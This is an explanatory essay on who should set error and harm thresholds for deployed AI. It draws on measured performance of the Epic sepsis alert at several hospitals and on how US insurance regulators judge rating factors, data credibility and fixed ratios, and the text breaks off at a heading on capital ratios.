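# Should regulators fix common error and harm thresholds for deployed AI systems?

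## What an error or harm threshold is and who can set it

Hospitals, banks, insurers and public agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) systems to make or guide decisions about people, and these systems sometimes make mistakes. An error or harm threshold is a stated level of mistakes or harm beyond which an organisation may not use a system or must examine it further. A regulator can set that level for everybody, or each organisation can set its own, as American hospitals do for software that warns of sepsis.

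Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment saves lives. The Epic Sepsis Model, from the medical-records company Epic Systems, is one of the most common products for warning staff about it. The model scores each patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches a chosen cut-off. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested that version at four health systems. For each system, they calculated the cut-off that would catch 60% of sepsis cases. At the University of Michigan the cut-off was 14, and it raised false alarms in 17% of hospital visits without sepsis. At MetroHealth in Cleveland it was 35, with false alarms in 4% of such visits.

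Two hospitals can therefore run the same product, catch the same share of cases and still differ fourfold in their false alarms. They can also choose to catch different shares. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, explain that Epic recommended a cut-off of 25 for a first evaluation and that each health system then picks its own. Two Boston-area hospital groups tested the product without sending alerts to staff. At Tufts Medicine, with the cut-off at 25, the software missed 38% of sepsis cases and raised false alarms in about 12% of the other visits. At Mass General Brigham, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, identified 9 as the cut-off with the best statistical balance. At that cut-off, the software missed about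 18% of cases and raised false alarms in 19% of the other visits. Mass General Brigham had trained its version on local patients and Tufts had not, so the cut-off does not explain the whole gap.

Either cut-off could be reasonable, because a hospital with more nurses available can check more false alarms. *Progress in sepsis prediction models* recommends considering intensive-care beds and staffing when choosing the cut-off.

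### Counting the mistakes

The Tufts figures give the counts behind the usual terms. Tuttle and colleagues report the sepsis row directly. The row below it follows from their finding that no alert fired in 87.6% of visits without sepsis.

| | Alert | No alert | Total visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis | 650 | 399 | 1,049 |
| No sepsis | 3,832 | 27,070 | 30,902 |
| Total | 4,482 | 27,469 | 31,951 |

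The false negative rate is the share of real cases that a system misses, which at Tufts was 38% (399 of 1,049). The false positive rate is the share of non-cases that it flags, which was 12.4% (3,832 of 30,902). The base rate is the share of the population that has the condition, which was 3.3% (1,049 of 31,951).

The base rate affects how likely an alert is to be correct. At Tufts, visits without sepsis outnumber visits with it by about 29 to one, so even a modest false positive rate produces six false alerts for each true one. If the software had the same two error rates at Oregon Health & Science University, where Wong and colleagues found a base rate of 7.1%, there would be fewer than three false alerts for each true one. At MetroHealth, with a base rate of 2.2%, there would be about nine.

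### Errors, harms, limits and triggers

An error threshold is a rate of mistakes above which a system may not be used or needs further examination. A health regulator might prohibit sepsis alerts that miss more than 40% of cases. (Hospital staff often call the score that triggers an alert a threshold too, but "cut-off" is a safer word for that.) A harm threshold sets a limit in terms of the probability and severity of harm. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) defines a "risk threshold" in the same terms. *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (Koessler and colleagues, 2024) sketches one in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to do a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. For a sepsis alert, the equivalent might be a ceiling on avoidable deaths per 100,000 admissions.

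Harm is closer to what patients care about, but errors are much easier to count. Wong and colleagues estimated error rates for four health systems to within a few percentage points, but did not design their study to detect any effect on deaths. The number of errors is only a rough guide to the amount of harm. A missed alert may harm nobody if a doctor has already noticed the infection, while a false alert may take two minutes of a nurse's time or lead to a course of needless antibiotics. For the most capable AI models, Koessler and colleagues similarly consider thresholds for risk more principled than thresholds for what a model can do, but harder to evaluate reliably.

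Either kind of threshold can be a limit or a trigger. A limit forbids anything beyond it, while a trigger only starts further testing or review. If 40% were a limit, a hospital whose software missed 45% of cases would have to switch it off. With a trigger, the hospital would have to find out why it missed so many, but could perhaps keep the alerts running in the meantime. Whether 40% is too strict depends a good deal on which one the regulator means.

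### Four decisions in one threshold

Anyone who sets a threshold has to decide what to measure, how to test it, what number to allow, and what happens when a system exceeds that number.

Choosing a measure is hard for sepsis because established definitions can give very different case counts. Dutta and colleagues applied three of them to the same 198,494 hospital visits. One definition yielded 5,832 cases and another 2,366. A rule about "missed cases" of sepsis therefore has no settled meaning until somebody picks the definition.

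The method of testing can matter as much. Tuttle and colleagues evaluated the same software on the same patients at the same cut-off. They found six false alerts for each true one when they judged each visit once, by its highest relevant score, and 24 when they judged the scores hour by hour. If a regulator allowed up to ten false alerts for each true one and left the testing method to hospitals, Tufts would pass only if it judged each visit once. A common threshold therefore sets a common standard only if somebody also fixes the measure and the test.

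The easiest part of a threshold to leave out is the consequence of missing it. In *Prospective evaluation of an automated method to identify patients with severe sepsis*, a hospital team set out to catch 80% of cases with a false positive rate of about 7.2%. The cut-off it chose met the false positive goal but caught only 76% of cases. The team kept that cut-off because an earlier tool had produced so many false positives that clinicians stopped paying attention. This may well have been sensible, but a goal is neither a limit nor a trigger if the team can miss it and carry on.

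The University of Michigan paused its sepsis alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported that there were too many. The published account does not mention any threshold rate that triggered the pause. Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021), in *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, found that the share of patients setting off an alert each day rose from 9% to 21% across the hospitals they studied, between three weeks before the first COVID-19 case and three weeks after it.

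A regulator can make some of the four decisions and leave the rest to others. Suppose a health department requires every hospital to use one definition of sepsis, to test the software on its own patients for three months before turning on the alerts, and to publish both error rates. Each hospital still chooses its own cut-off and tolerable error rates, but any hospital whose software misses more than half of all cases must undergo a review. The department sets the measure, the test and the trigger for review, while hospitals set the everyday thresholds, so the scheme is not simply central or local. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) describes a similar separation in the work of the regulation scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin, who treat deciding what level of risk is acceptable as a different task from assessing the risk.

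### Developers and deployers

A threshold also has to bind someone, and there are good reasons to choose either the developer, which builds the AI system, or the deployer, which uses it. For the sepsis model, the developer is Epic and the deployer is a hospital. The developer knows the design, can test before sale, and can correct a fault once for all its customers. The deployer controls much that the developer does not, including the cut-off and what nurses do when an alert fires.

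The roles of developer and deployer sometimes overlap. At Mass General Brigham, Epic specified the model's structure and inputs, and the hospital group then trained it on about 250,000 of its own visits, so both affected the error rates that Dutta and colleagues measured. Under the EU's AI Act, the main duties for high-risk systems fall on the developer, or "provider". According to Fry, the provider must complete an assessment before the system goes to market, and deployers then monitor it and report serious incidents. A limit on missed cases could apply at either stage, and a product might meet it on the developer's test data but exceed it on a particular hospital's patients.

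### Why insurance is the precedent

Insurance has long raised a similar problem. An insurer cannot know which drivers will crash or which houses will burn, so it predicts losses from characteristics such as age or driving record and charges accordingly. These statistical predictions affect much of the public and are a poor guide to many individuals, since plenty of drivers in groups charged high premiums never make a claim. Customers often cannot go without cover, because the law or a mortgage lender requires it.

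Regulators have had to decide which of these predictions are acceptable. They consider, among other things, whether a difference in price matches a difference in expected cost. They have sometimes used uniform numbers and sometimes judged each insurer's evidence on its merits, so their experience is relevant to the arguments both for and against common thresholds for AI. The parallel is imperfect because a sepsis alert turns out to be right or wrong about a patient, whereas a price reflects an average over many customers, and one customer's claims can hardly prove it wrong.

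### Who regulates insurance in the United States

In the United States, insurance regulation is mostly left to the states. New Hampshire created the first post of state insurance commissioner in 1850, according to the Center for the Study of Federalism's *McCarran-Ferguson Act*, and by 1871 nearly every state had some insurance legislation. The Supreme Court supported this arrangement in 1869, when it held that insurance was not interstate commerce, but it held the opposite in 1944. Congress restored the arrangement the following year with the McCarran-Ferguson Act. Under the Act, now in the U.S. Code chapter *Regulation of Insurance* (2023), the business of insurance "shall be subject to the laws of the several States", and a federal statute overrides state insurance law only if it specifically relates to insurance. Congress can therefore still regulate insurance itself by passing such a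 statute.

The bill came from the regulators themselves, through the National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC). The chief insurance regulators of the 50 states, the District of Columbia and five territories govern the NAIC (*Celebrating 80 Years of McCarran-Ferguson*, NAIC, 2025). After 1945 they used it to write model laws, partly to limit future federal intervention. According to NAIC's *McCarran-Ferguson Act*, those models are the source of the standard that rates should not be "excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory" and of the requirement that insurers file their rates. The NAIC cannot impose its model laws. A model law has no effect until a state enacts it, as IRMI's *What Is an Insurance Model Law* points out, and states may amend it first.

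State regulators are taking a similar approach to insurers' use of AI. In 2026 twelve states piloted the NAIC's AI Risk Evaluation Supplement, a shared set of questions about how insurers use and oversee AI. PYMNTS's *Insurance Regulators Get Schooled on AI Governance* (2026) describes it as neither a rating system nor a new law, and reports that some states built the questions into scheduled examinations while others sent them as a questionnaire. The states therefore have a common way to gather evidence but no common numerical limit on error. Insurance Journal's *California Seeks Insurer Input on AI Use, Public Workshop Planned* (2026) reports that California, one of the twelve, also asked insurers in November about their AI use.

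A state insurance commissioner is a central authority to an insurer in Iowa but a local one to Congress. Whether a regulator or a firm should decide is therefore a separate question from whether there should be one regulator or fifty. Marc Rowan, chief executive of the investment firm Apollo, raised the second question in September 2026. Claims Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026) reports that Rowan warned states may loosen their rules to attract insurers. In a letter to Senator Elizabeth Warren that same week, the NAIC said the state system was adapting as it should. That dispute was about insurers' solvency and investments, but states that set their own AI thresholds could face the same temptation.

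### Three positions on AI

Specialists tend to oppose letting either AI companies or governments set thresholds alone. Schuett and colleagues asked 166 experts to rate statements about thresholds for advanced AI on a scale from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The proposal that AI companies alone should set them averaged −1.43, the lowest score in the survey, while the same proposal for governments averaged −0.42. The survey covered highly capable general systems, and opinion on hospital alerts or loan models might differ.

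There are three main positions on who should set thresholds for deployed systems. The first is that regulators should fix the numbers, so that everyone affected by a given kind of system has the same protection. The second is that each deployer should set its own, because it knows its uses and users best. The third is that regulators should fix the measure, the test and perhaps an outer limit, while deployers choose the threshold within any such limit.

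## How insurance regulators judge a rating factor

American car insurers face much the same legal test in every state, but each insurer works out its own prices and a state regulator judges the evidence for those prices. The closest equivalent for AI would divide the decision about thresholds between regulators and deployers.

### The statutory test

Insurance rates must not be excessive, inadequate or unfairly discriminatory. Roughly, an excessive rate gives the insurer an unreasonable profit, and an inadequate one is too low to cover expected claims and expenses. Unfair discrimination concerns the differences between customers' prices. Under Rhode Island's statute, reproduced by Counsel Stack, it exists if "price differentials fail to reflect equitably the differences in expected losses and expenses", after allowing for practical limitations.

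Insurers routinely discriminate in the sense of charging different people different prices. *Principles of State Insurance Unfair Discrimination Law* (Shapo, 2020) cites an example from an NAIC handbook in which charging a man and a woman different prices is discriminatory, but unfair only if differences in expected cost cannot reasonably explain it. Nat Shapo, a former Illinois insurance director now in private legal practice, wants regulators to keep to this cost-based reading.

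Shapo traces the rule to the Robinson-Patman Act, a federal law against charging buyers different prices for the same goods unless costs differ. The McCarran-Ferguson Act gave the states three years to pass rating laws if they wanted to keep Robinson-Patman and the other antitrust laws from applying to insurance, and the states quickly passed them.

The wording of those laws does not require an insurer to separate its customers as finely as its data would permit. In Nevada and Minnesota, a rate is unfairly discriminatory only if it "clearly fails" to reflect the difference in costs, while Louisiana's law accepts "reasonable accuracy". Rhode Island also allows an insurer to average its rates broadly across the members of a group policy.

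### From filing to decision

A review starts with a rate filing, the document in which an insurer sets out its prices and the evidence for them. Under a "prior approval" law, the insurer must wait for the regulator's consent before charging the new prices. Under a "use and file" law, it can charge them first and file afterwards. In Missouri, for example, casualty insurers outside commercial lines must file within ten days after the new rates take effect, according to the Department of Commerce and Insurance's *Rate Regulatory Law Interpretations*.

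New York tightened its rules on 27 November 2026. Its car insurers could previously raise their average rates up to twice in 12 months without approval, provided the combined increase stayed below 5%. They now need approval for any increase, according to *New York Finalizes Rule Requiring Prior Approval of Auto Rate Increases* (Simpson, 2026). The 5% threshold triggered review based on the size of the overall increase, not the accuracy of any rating factor. The National Council of Insurance Legislators (NCOIL), a body of state lawmakers, prefers a lighter approach. Its model law, the *Property/Casualty Insurance Modernization Act* (2026), would introduce use and file for household policies such as car and home insurance.

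The evidence in a filing starts with several years of premiums, claims and expenses. Actuaries adjust these figures for rising costs, claims that are still growing, and catastrophes that would distort a short record. They then calculate how much the insurer needs to collect overall and divide that sum among classes of customer. Under the Michigan Administrative Code, a justification needs "actual and credible loss and expense statistics", but an insurer offering a new kind of cover can rely on reasonable expectations.

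The filing should also contain statistical support for each rating factor. If that support is weak, the regulator can ask questions, and the insurer can respond with more evidence or an amended filing. A regulator with prior-approval powers can refuse the filing. In a use-and-file state, the regulator has to act against prices that customers are already paying.

Many state insurance departments have no actuary on staff. They can ask the NAIC for a technical review of a model, but the state still decides whether to accept it. NAIC staff do not recommend accepting or rejecting the model or any variable in it, according to the manual for these reviews (NAIC, 2025).

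### A worked example

Suppose an insurer divides its drivers into two classes. Class A has 10,000 car-years (a car-year is one car insured for one year) and class B has 5,000. Each policy costs $60 a year to administer, and expenses that rise with the price, such as commission and premium tax, take 25% of it. Leaving profit aside, the price that just covers the insurer's costs is:

price = (expected losses + fixed expense) ÷ (1 − variable expense share)

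For class A, that is ($300 + $60) ÷ 0.75, or $480.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Car-years | 10,000 | 5,000 |
| Total losses | $3.0m | $2.25m |
| Losses per car-year | $300 | $450 |
| Price that covers costs | $480 | $680 |
| Price at a ratio of 2.0, same total premium | $410 | $820 |

Class B's losses are 1.5 times class A's, but its price is only 1.42 times as high, because the $60 is the same for everyone. An insurer that set prices in proportion to losses would overcharge class B a little.

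Suppose the insurer instead files a ratio of 2.0. To still collect $8.2 million in total, it has to charge $410 in class A and $820 in class B. Its rates overall are neither excessive nor inadequate, but each driver in class B pays $140 more than the costs justify and each driver in class A pays $70 less. The rule on unfair discrimination is meant to prevent this kind of difference.

To justify a factor of 2.0 with class A still at $480, the insurer would have to show that class B's expected losses are $660 per car rather than $450, or that its policies cost $270 to administer rather than $60, or some mixture of the two. It might argue that repair costs are rising faster for the cars in class B, or that the years in the sample were unusually mild. A reviewer would want figures for either claim but could not refuse the filing just because 2.0 looks high, since another insurer with different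 customers might easily support that factor.

### How much data is enough

The $450 is an estimate, and a few bad accidents could have pushed it up. Actuaries use the word "credibility" for how much weight to give a set of data. The classical standard for full credibility is 1,082 claims, which gives a 90% chance that the observed number of claims will fall within 5% of the expected number.

If claims occur independently and at a steady rate, their number roughly follows a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean. With *n* expected claims, the standard deviation is √*n*, or 1/√*n* of the total. About 90% of a normal distribution lies within 1.645 standard deviations of its mean, so the standard requires 1.645/√*n* to be no more than 0.05. This means *n* must be at least (1.645/0.05)², or about 1,082.

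The 90% probability and the 5% margin are both choices. Raising the probability to 95% would require 1,537 claims, while keeping it at 90% and widening the margin to 10% would require 271. The standard also ignores differences in the size of claims. If the standard deviation of claim size is twice the average, an insurer needs five times as many claims, about 5,400, to estimate total losses equally well. The standard also assumes that claims are independent, which is not always true, since one hailstorm can damage every car in a town.

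If every claim in the worked example cost $5,000, class A had 600 claims and class B had 450, both fewer than the 1,082 needed for full credibility. A common remedy is to weight each class's own experience by √(claims ÷ 1,082) and give the remaining weight to a broader average, here the $350 for both classes together. The weights are 0.74 for class A and 0.64 for class B, and the estimated losses become about $313 and $414. Prices would then be about $497 and $633, before a correction of about 1% to keep total premiums level with total losses.

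The ratio has fallen from 1.42 to 1.27, even though the underlying loss figures are the same. A small insurer can therefore justify a smaller price difference than a large one with the same average losses. Falling short of 1,082 reduces the weight on the insurer's own data but does not forbid anything, even though the number looks like a uniform threshold.

### What reviewers ask of a predictive model

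Most car and home insurers now estimate the effects of many characteristics at once, usually with a generalised linear model (GLM). This matters because characteristics overlap. If young drivers also tend to own older cars, comparing one characteristic at a time may count the same risk twice. In a common version of the GLM, the logarithm of the expected loss is a sum of effects:

log(expected loss) = *b*₀ + *b*₁*x*₁ + *b*₂*x*₂ + …

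Each characteristic then multiplies the expected loss. A coefficient of 0.405 for membership of class B, for instance, multiplies it by 1.5.

The NAIC's *Regulatory Review of Predictive Models* (2020) is a guide for state officials who review such models, and it ranks its questions in four levels. Level 1 covers what a reviewer needs to begin, such as data sources, the treatment of missing values and model fit. Level 2 adds detail for all but the simplest models. Levels 3 and 4 are for concerns the earlier answers have not resolved. The NAIC expects insurers to have more than half of the information on file already.

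Several of the questions concern whether an association could be due to chance. Reviewers should find out whether the insurer tested the model on data not used to build it, and check the p-value for each variable, which is the probability of seeing an association at least as strong as the observed one if there were really none. The NAIC advises that p-values above 5% "are large and should be questioned", but accepts that business judgment can sometimes support them.

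It also warns that a low p-value can mislead when the insurer has tried many variables. An insurer that tests 1,000 useless variables should expect about one of them to reach a p-value of 0.001 by luck. A reviewer can detect this by asking for the list of variables that the insurer tried and rejected. But the NAIC puts that request in Level 4, for cases of serious concern, and many reviewers may therefore never ask for the list.

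Other questions rely more on common sense. If an insurer uses murder or theft statistics to predict wind damage, it should explain why. If a characteristic is associated with 30% lower losses on its own but 25% higher losses in the generalized linear model, the reviewer may suspect that the model's estimate reflects the effect of something else. Reviewers should also ask how much individual customers' premiums will change, and how customers can correct errors in data the insurer got from outside sources.

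The GLM does not solve the credibility problem either. According to the NAIC, it effectively treats its data as fully credible however few there are, although wide confidence intervals can show that there are too few. In 2024 the NAIC added *Appendix B-RGLM*, which extends the guidance to GLMs that penalise complexity.

### Actuarial standards and the absence of a pass mark

Actuaries must also follow their profession's standard on risk classification, Actuarial Standard of Practice No. 12 (ASOP 12). The Actuarial Standards Board (ASB) adopted the current text, *Risk Classification (for All Practice Areas)*, in December 2005 and has since proposed a revision. Under the 2005 text, an actuary should choose characteristics that have a demonstrable relationship to expected outcomes such as cost. The actuary should also consider whether a characteristic is objective, practical and lawful, and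 whether the resulting classes are large enough to give credible statistics. The proposed revision would cover actuaries who review a classification as well as those who design one, according to *ASB Approves Exposure Draft of Proposed Revision of ASOP No. 12*.

Neither the NAIC guide nor ASOP 12 sets a minimum for predictive accuracy. The closest thing to one is the 5% p-value threshold, which reviewers use to decide when to ask questions. It concerns whether an association is real rather than how well the model predicts, and with millions of policies, even a trivial effect can have a tiny p-value. Reviewers expect a new model to separate high-risk from low-risk customers better than the one it replaces, but neither model has to reach a minimum. The NAIC states that its best practices are not intended to create standards for filings. *The Life of an ASOP*, in The Actuary, describes actuarial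 standards in general as "not meant to be rigid rules".

This makes sense because even a perfectly fair price would predict individual drivers' claims poorly, when at least 91% of class B's car-years pass without a claim. The best achievable accuracy also varies with the type of insurance and the data available. A minimum accuracy low enough for every line of business to meet might reject very little.

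Because there is no pass mark, what insurers do when a model starts to fail matters more. In August 2026, Edin Imsirovic of the insurance rating agency AM Best told state regulators that they should look for evidence of action, such as a changed threshold or added human review. Imsirovic said that a monitoring dashboard that never leads to changes is weak evidence, according to the minutes of the NAIC's *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence (H) Working Group* (2026).

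### Correlation and cause

American courts have mostly held that it does not matter why a factor predicts claims. Florida's insurance commissioner tried to ban the use of sex, marital status and school grades in car insurance on the ground that they did not cause losses. In 1983 an appeal court rejected this argument and held that the most equitable factors were the most actuarially sound. Shapo cites the case as part of a consensus, and adds that in the 1970s the NAIC voted down a proposal to judge factors by criteria that included causality and social acceptability. ASOP 12 also does not require an actuary to prove cause and effect.

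Insurers have defended this position firmly. When the NAIC was drafting its guide, NAMIC, a trade body for mutual insurers, argued in *The State Rating Statutes and Constitutional Policymaking* that the draft told regulators to make insurers show causation, and that this was a major change with no basis in law. Under the final version, reviewers can ask for a "rational explanation" of why a variable should raise or lower losses. The explanation should go beyond correlation, but the NAIC considers proof of causation impractical and does not expect it.

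Regulators might require evidence that a rating factor causes losses because a correlation with no known mechanism may not last, and because customers can do little to reduce a risk if nobody knows what produces it. But insurers cannot run experiments on who crashes, so a strict rule would exclude many useful predictors, and low-risk drivers would then pay more to cover everyone else. Requiring only a rational explanation is a reasonable compromise, though a fairly weak filter. It should stop an insurer from using murder statistics to price wind damage, but a resourceful analyst can find a plausible explanation for most correlations.

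### Proxies and disparate impact

A factor that does not mention race can still produce higher prices for one racial group. This is disparate impact, and cost-based pricing does not prevent it. In the worked example, suppose a protected group makes up 20% of class A and 50% of class B, and the insurer charges the cost-based prices of $480 and $680. Members of the group pay an average of $591, while everyone else pays an average of $528. Each price matches the average cost of its class, so the insurer passes the statutory test.

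The same loss figures could also conceal a proxy, a factor that predicts losses because it stands in for something else. If the split between classes A and B had nothing to do with driving, but members of the protected group averaged $700 a year in losses and everyone else averaged $200, class A's average could still be $300 and class B's $450. The filing would look the same, but the half of class B's drivers outside the group would be paying $680 because they shared a class with its members. A reviewer would need data on group membership as well as losses by class to tell the two situations apart.

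State legislators have treated disparate impact and proxy discrimination differently. Senator Neil Breslin told fellow lawmakers that, as a general matter, disparate impact "has always been legal within the insurance industry" (NCOIL, 2021), but NCOIL's model law treats proxy discrimination as unfair discrimination. David Eckles, a professor who advised NCOIL, considered disparate impact relatively easy to establish and proxy discrimination harder (Eckles, 2021). Eckles added that a legislature can ban a factor even if it predicts losses.

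Shapo argues that such bans are the proper remedy because lawmakers can weigh one factor's predictive value against its social unfairness. A disparate-impact test for every factor, in Shapo's view, would leave insurers unsure which prices were lawful. The concern about certainty is fair, but relying on bans leaves regulators little they can do about a harmful factor until a legislature acts, and insurers can now add variables much faster than legislatures can study them. The NAIC guide does not help regulators with this problem, since it lists proxies and disparate impact as outside its scope. Some states have since tried numerical tests for bias.

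### The evidence on credit scores

The best-known dispute of this kind concerns credit-based insurance scores, which insurers calculate from information such as missed payments and outstanding debt. In 2007 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection agency, published a study of car insurance policies from 2000 and 2001. It found that the scores predicted claims. Adding them to the other rating factors raised the average predicted risk by 10% for African Americans and 4.2% for Hispanics, and lowered it by 1.6% for non-Hispanic whites and 4.9% for Asian Americans.

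The FTC then added race and ethnicity to its models to check whether the scores were a proxy for them. The scores still predicted claims, including within each group, and only a small part of their effect came from standing in for group membership. The FTC also tried to build a score that predicted equally well with smaller gaps between groups, but could not. On this evidence, credit scores had both a basis in cost and a disparate impact. But the data are about 25 years old, and the study did not settle why people with poor credit make more claims.

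Later research has covered prices more than costs. In 2023 the Consumer Federation of America, an advocacy group, reported in *The One Hundred Percent Penalty* that safe drivers with poor credit typically paid about twice as much as those with excellent credit. A gap that size is not unlawful in itself, but an insurer needs a lot of evidence to support it. Because some expenses are fixed, an insurer can justify doubling the price only if expected losses more than double. In the worked example, they had to be 2.2 times as high. Regulators cannot tell from quoted prices alone whether losses differ by that much.

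Missouri's insurance department studied a related complaint that insurers charged minority neighbourhoods more than their risk warranted. It found that higher urban rates "seem to be entirely accounted for by higher payouts", according to Shapo, who places the report in the NAIC's 2018 proceedings. The finding supports the insurers on cost, but it concerns whole areas and offers little evidence about credit scores.

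### Missouri's proposal

In November 2026 Missouri proposed requiring actuarial justification for all car insurance rates by 2028 (Romero, 2026, *Missouri targets not-at-fault surcharges in auto rate overhaul*). The state already has a law against unfairly discriminatory rates, but a ban on unsupported price differences is weaker if insurers do not routinely have to submit evidence for them. The proposal would presumably narrow that gap, though it would also give the state's insurance department much more material to review.

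A second proposed rule would ban surcharges on drivers after accidents that were not their fault. The Missouri Code of State Regulations' *Rate Increases* already treats some such increases as unfairly discriminatory. The ban would apply even if an insurer could justify the surcharge actuarially, for example with figures showing that drivers who have been hit by others later make more claims.

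## Where insurance regulators use uniform numbers and where they do not

Insurance rules can require evidence for prices or ban a factor outright, as Missouri's two proposals would do. Other rules set a number that every company must meet, and sometimes regulators ask every company the same questions without setting a number. A single health insurer can be subject to all of these at once.

### The same words, different results

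State laws forbid unfairly discriminatory rates in similar words, but states disagree about which characteristics insurers may use. *Understanding Insurance Antidiscrimination Laws* (Ronen Avraham, Kyle Logue and Daniel Schwarcz, 2014) collects the relevant laws of all 50 states and the District of Columbia for car, property, life, health and disability insurance. It covers characteristics including race, sex, age and credit history, and scores each law on a scale from express permission, through silence, to an outright ban.

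The scores varied widely across states, kinds of insurance and characteristics. Avraham and colleagues had expected strict rules on race, the least controversial ban, almost everywhere, but many states had no law specifically restricting its use. Insurers in those states are still subject to the general rule on unfair discrimination and to a federal law from 1866 that prohibits racial discrimination in contracts, so the lack of a specific law does not mean that they openly price by race.

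States differ widely on whether car insurers may use sex, age and credit history. Hawaii prohibits all three, along with marital status and length of driving experience. Massachusetts prohibits sex and credit history but lets insurers consider driving experience. Most states allow all of these factors if the insurer has data to support them.

A state can treat the same characteristic in opposite ways for different types of insurance or at different times. California has banned sex-based pricing in car insurance since 2019, yet its insurance code requires sex-based differences in the prices or benefits of individual life insurance. Montana banned sex-based pricing in 1985 and lifted the ban in 2021.

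State rules differ mostly because states disagree about which predictions are fair to use. Differences in cost cannot explain much of the variation, since age presumably predicts crashes in both Nevada and Hawaii.

State insurance regulators can also disagree about a single company's plan. In 2013 Allstate told Maryland that, according to a new risk model, most of its car customers there were paying the wrong price. Allstate proposed to adjust each customer's price with an algorithm that also considered how likely the customer was to leave, instead of moving everyone to the new price at once. Maryland rejected the plan as discriminatory. The Markup and Consumer Reports investigated the plan in 2020 and reported that other states had allowed Allstate to use similar adjustments.

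Maryland had the better argument on a strict reading of the cost test, because two drivers with the same expected losses could have paid different prices under the plan. But the shared standard does not settle the question, and a state that accepted such a plan could reply that phasing in new prices protects customers from sudden increases and that the statute's wording leaves room for practical compromises.

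### Bans and rankings of factors

California voters went further than the usual cost test in 1988 by passing Proposition 103. The law requires insurers to base car insurance prices on three factors, in decreasing order of importance: the driver's safety record, miles driven each year and years of driving experience. The insurance commissioner can approve optional factors that have a substantial relationship to the risk of loss.

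To enforce the ranking, the state's regulations give each factor a weight, which is roughly the average amount by which the factor moves premiums up or down. Suppose that in an insurer's data, safety record moves the average premium by $200, mileage by $110, experience by $90 and vehicle type by $150. Vehicle type is an optional factor and may not outweigh experience, so these figures break the rule. To comply, the insurer can either shrink the effect of vehicle type below $90 ("tempering" in the regulations) or exaggerate the effects of experience and mileage ("pumping"). Either way, its prices no longer follow its own estimates of cost.

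The method of measurement changed the result here, as it did for sepsis alerts. Until 2006 California compared the average weight of the optional factors with the weight of driving experience. An insurer could therefore give one optional factor, such as the driver's neighbourhood, more weight than driving record if it also used enough trivial factors to keep the average down. Consumer groups sued, but a state appeal court upheld the method in 2000. The later regulations compare each optional factor separately, which is much closer to how a voter would have understood the ranking.

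The state can also take a factor off the optional list. In September 2026 Commissioner Ricardo Lara proposed to remove marital status, which insurers had been able to use since 1996. Lara said that prices should depend "on how you drive, not whether you're married", and that marital status has nothing to do with how someone behaves behind the wheel, according to Insurance Journal's *California Insurance Commissioner Proposes End to Marital Status Use in Auto Rates* (2026). But the commissioner can only approve optional factors that are related to the risk of loss, so the state had accepted for 30 years that marital status was a useful predictor. The better argument for the change is that drivers should not pay more for being single, even if single drivers make more claims.

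The European Union reached a similar position on sex through its highest court. A 2004 directive barred insurers from charging men and women different prices, but let member states allow this where accurate statistics showed that sex was a determining factor in the risk. The Belgian consumer association Test-Achats challenged Belgium's use of this exception. In March 2011 the Court of Justice struck down the exception with effect from 21 December 2012, ruling that an exception with no end date defeated the directive's aim of equal treatment.

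The judges did not dispute the statistics, but they treated men and women as comparable for pricing even where their average claims differed. The Florida court that upheld the use of sex in 1983 had reasoned that the most accurate factor was the fairest. Better data would not have resolved this disagreement about fairness.

A ban of this kind is simple to state and applies even when good evidence supports using the banned factor, but other factors can carry some of the same information. In guidelines issued after the ruling, the European Commission said insurers could still price by engine size, even though men tend to drive more powerful cars, because engine size is a risk factor in its own right. Men may therefore still pay more on average. Proposition 103 instead allows insurers to use only the three required factors and those on the approved list, which makes it harder to introduce a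 new proxy.

### Fixed ratios in health insurance

The clearest fixed numbers are in the Affordable Care Act, the federal health insurance law of 2010. The law lets insurers vary the price of a plan for individuals and small employers only by family size, area, age and tobacco use. Insurers may charge the oldest adults at most three times as much as the youngest, and tobacco users at most 1.5 times as much as other people. An insurer that used both limits in full could charge a 64-year-old smoker 4.5 times as much as a 21-year-old non-smoker.

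The age limit deliberately keeps premiums from matching expected costs, since people in their early sixties use nearly five times as much care as people in their early twenties. Suppose a plan has equal numbers of younger and older customers, with expected costs of $2,400 a year for each younger customer and $12,000 for each older one. To cover these costs at a ratio of three to one, the insurer has to charge $3,600 and $10,800. Before any government subsidy, each younger customer pays $1,200 more than the expected cost, and each older customer pays $1,200 less.

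The ratio of three is a choice about how much younger people should contribute to older people's care, so no study could show that it is correct. Politicians have contested it on those terms. In 2017 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have raised the limit to five, but the Senate did not pass it. States can set a tighter limit than the federal one, and New York and Vermont do not allow prices to vary by age.

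The Act also requires insurers to spend a minimum share of their premiums, after taxes and fees, on medical care and on improving its quality. This share, called the medical loss ratio, must be at least 80% for individual and small-group plans and 85% for large-group plans. An insurer that falls short must refund the difference to its customers. For example, an insurer that collects $100 million in the individual market, after taxes and fees, and spends $76 million on care and quality improvement owes $4 million.

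Congress allowed some flexibility in this figure. The calculation uses three years of data, and federal rules adjust the ratio for insurers with few customers, whose costs can vary widely by chance. An insurer with 1,000 customer-years (one customer covered for one year) adds 8.3 percentage points to its ratio. With 10,000 it adds 2.6 points, and with 75,000 it adds nothing. Ten times as much data cuts the adjustment by a factor of about 3.2, or √10, because chance variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the amount of data. This is also why actuaries want more than 1,000 claims before they fully trust an average. Insurers with fewer than 1,000 customer-years are presumed to comply.

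Federal officials could also lower the floor for a state where 80% might drive insurers out of the market. In 2011, Maine persuaded them to accept 65% in its individual market. The law has one main number, an explicit allowance for small samples and a way to make exceptions. A common error threshold for AI might need all three.

### Capital ratios that start an intervention

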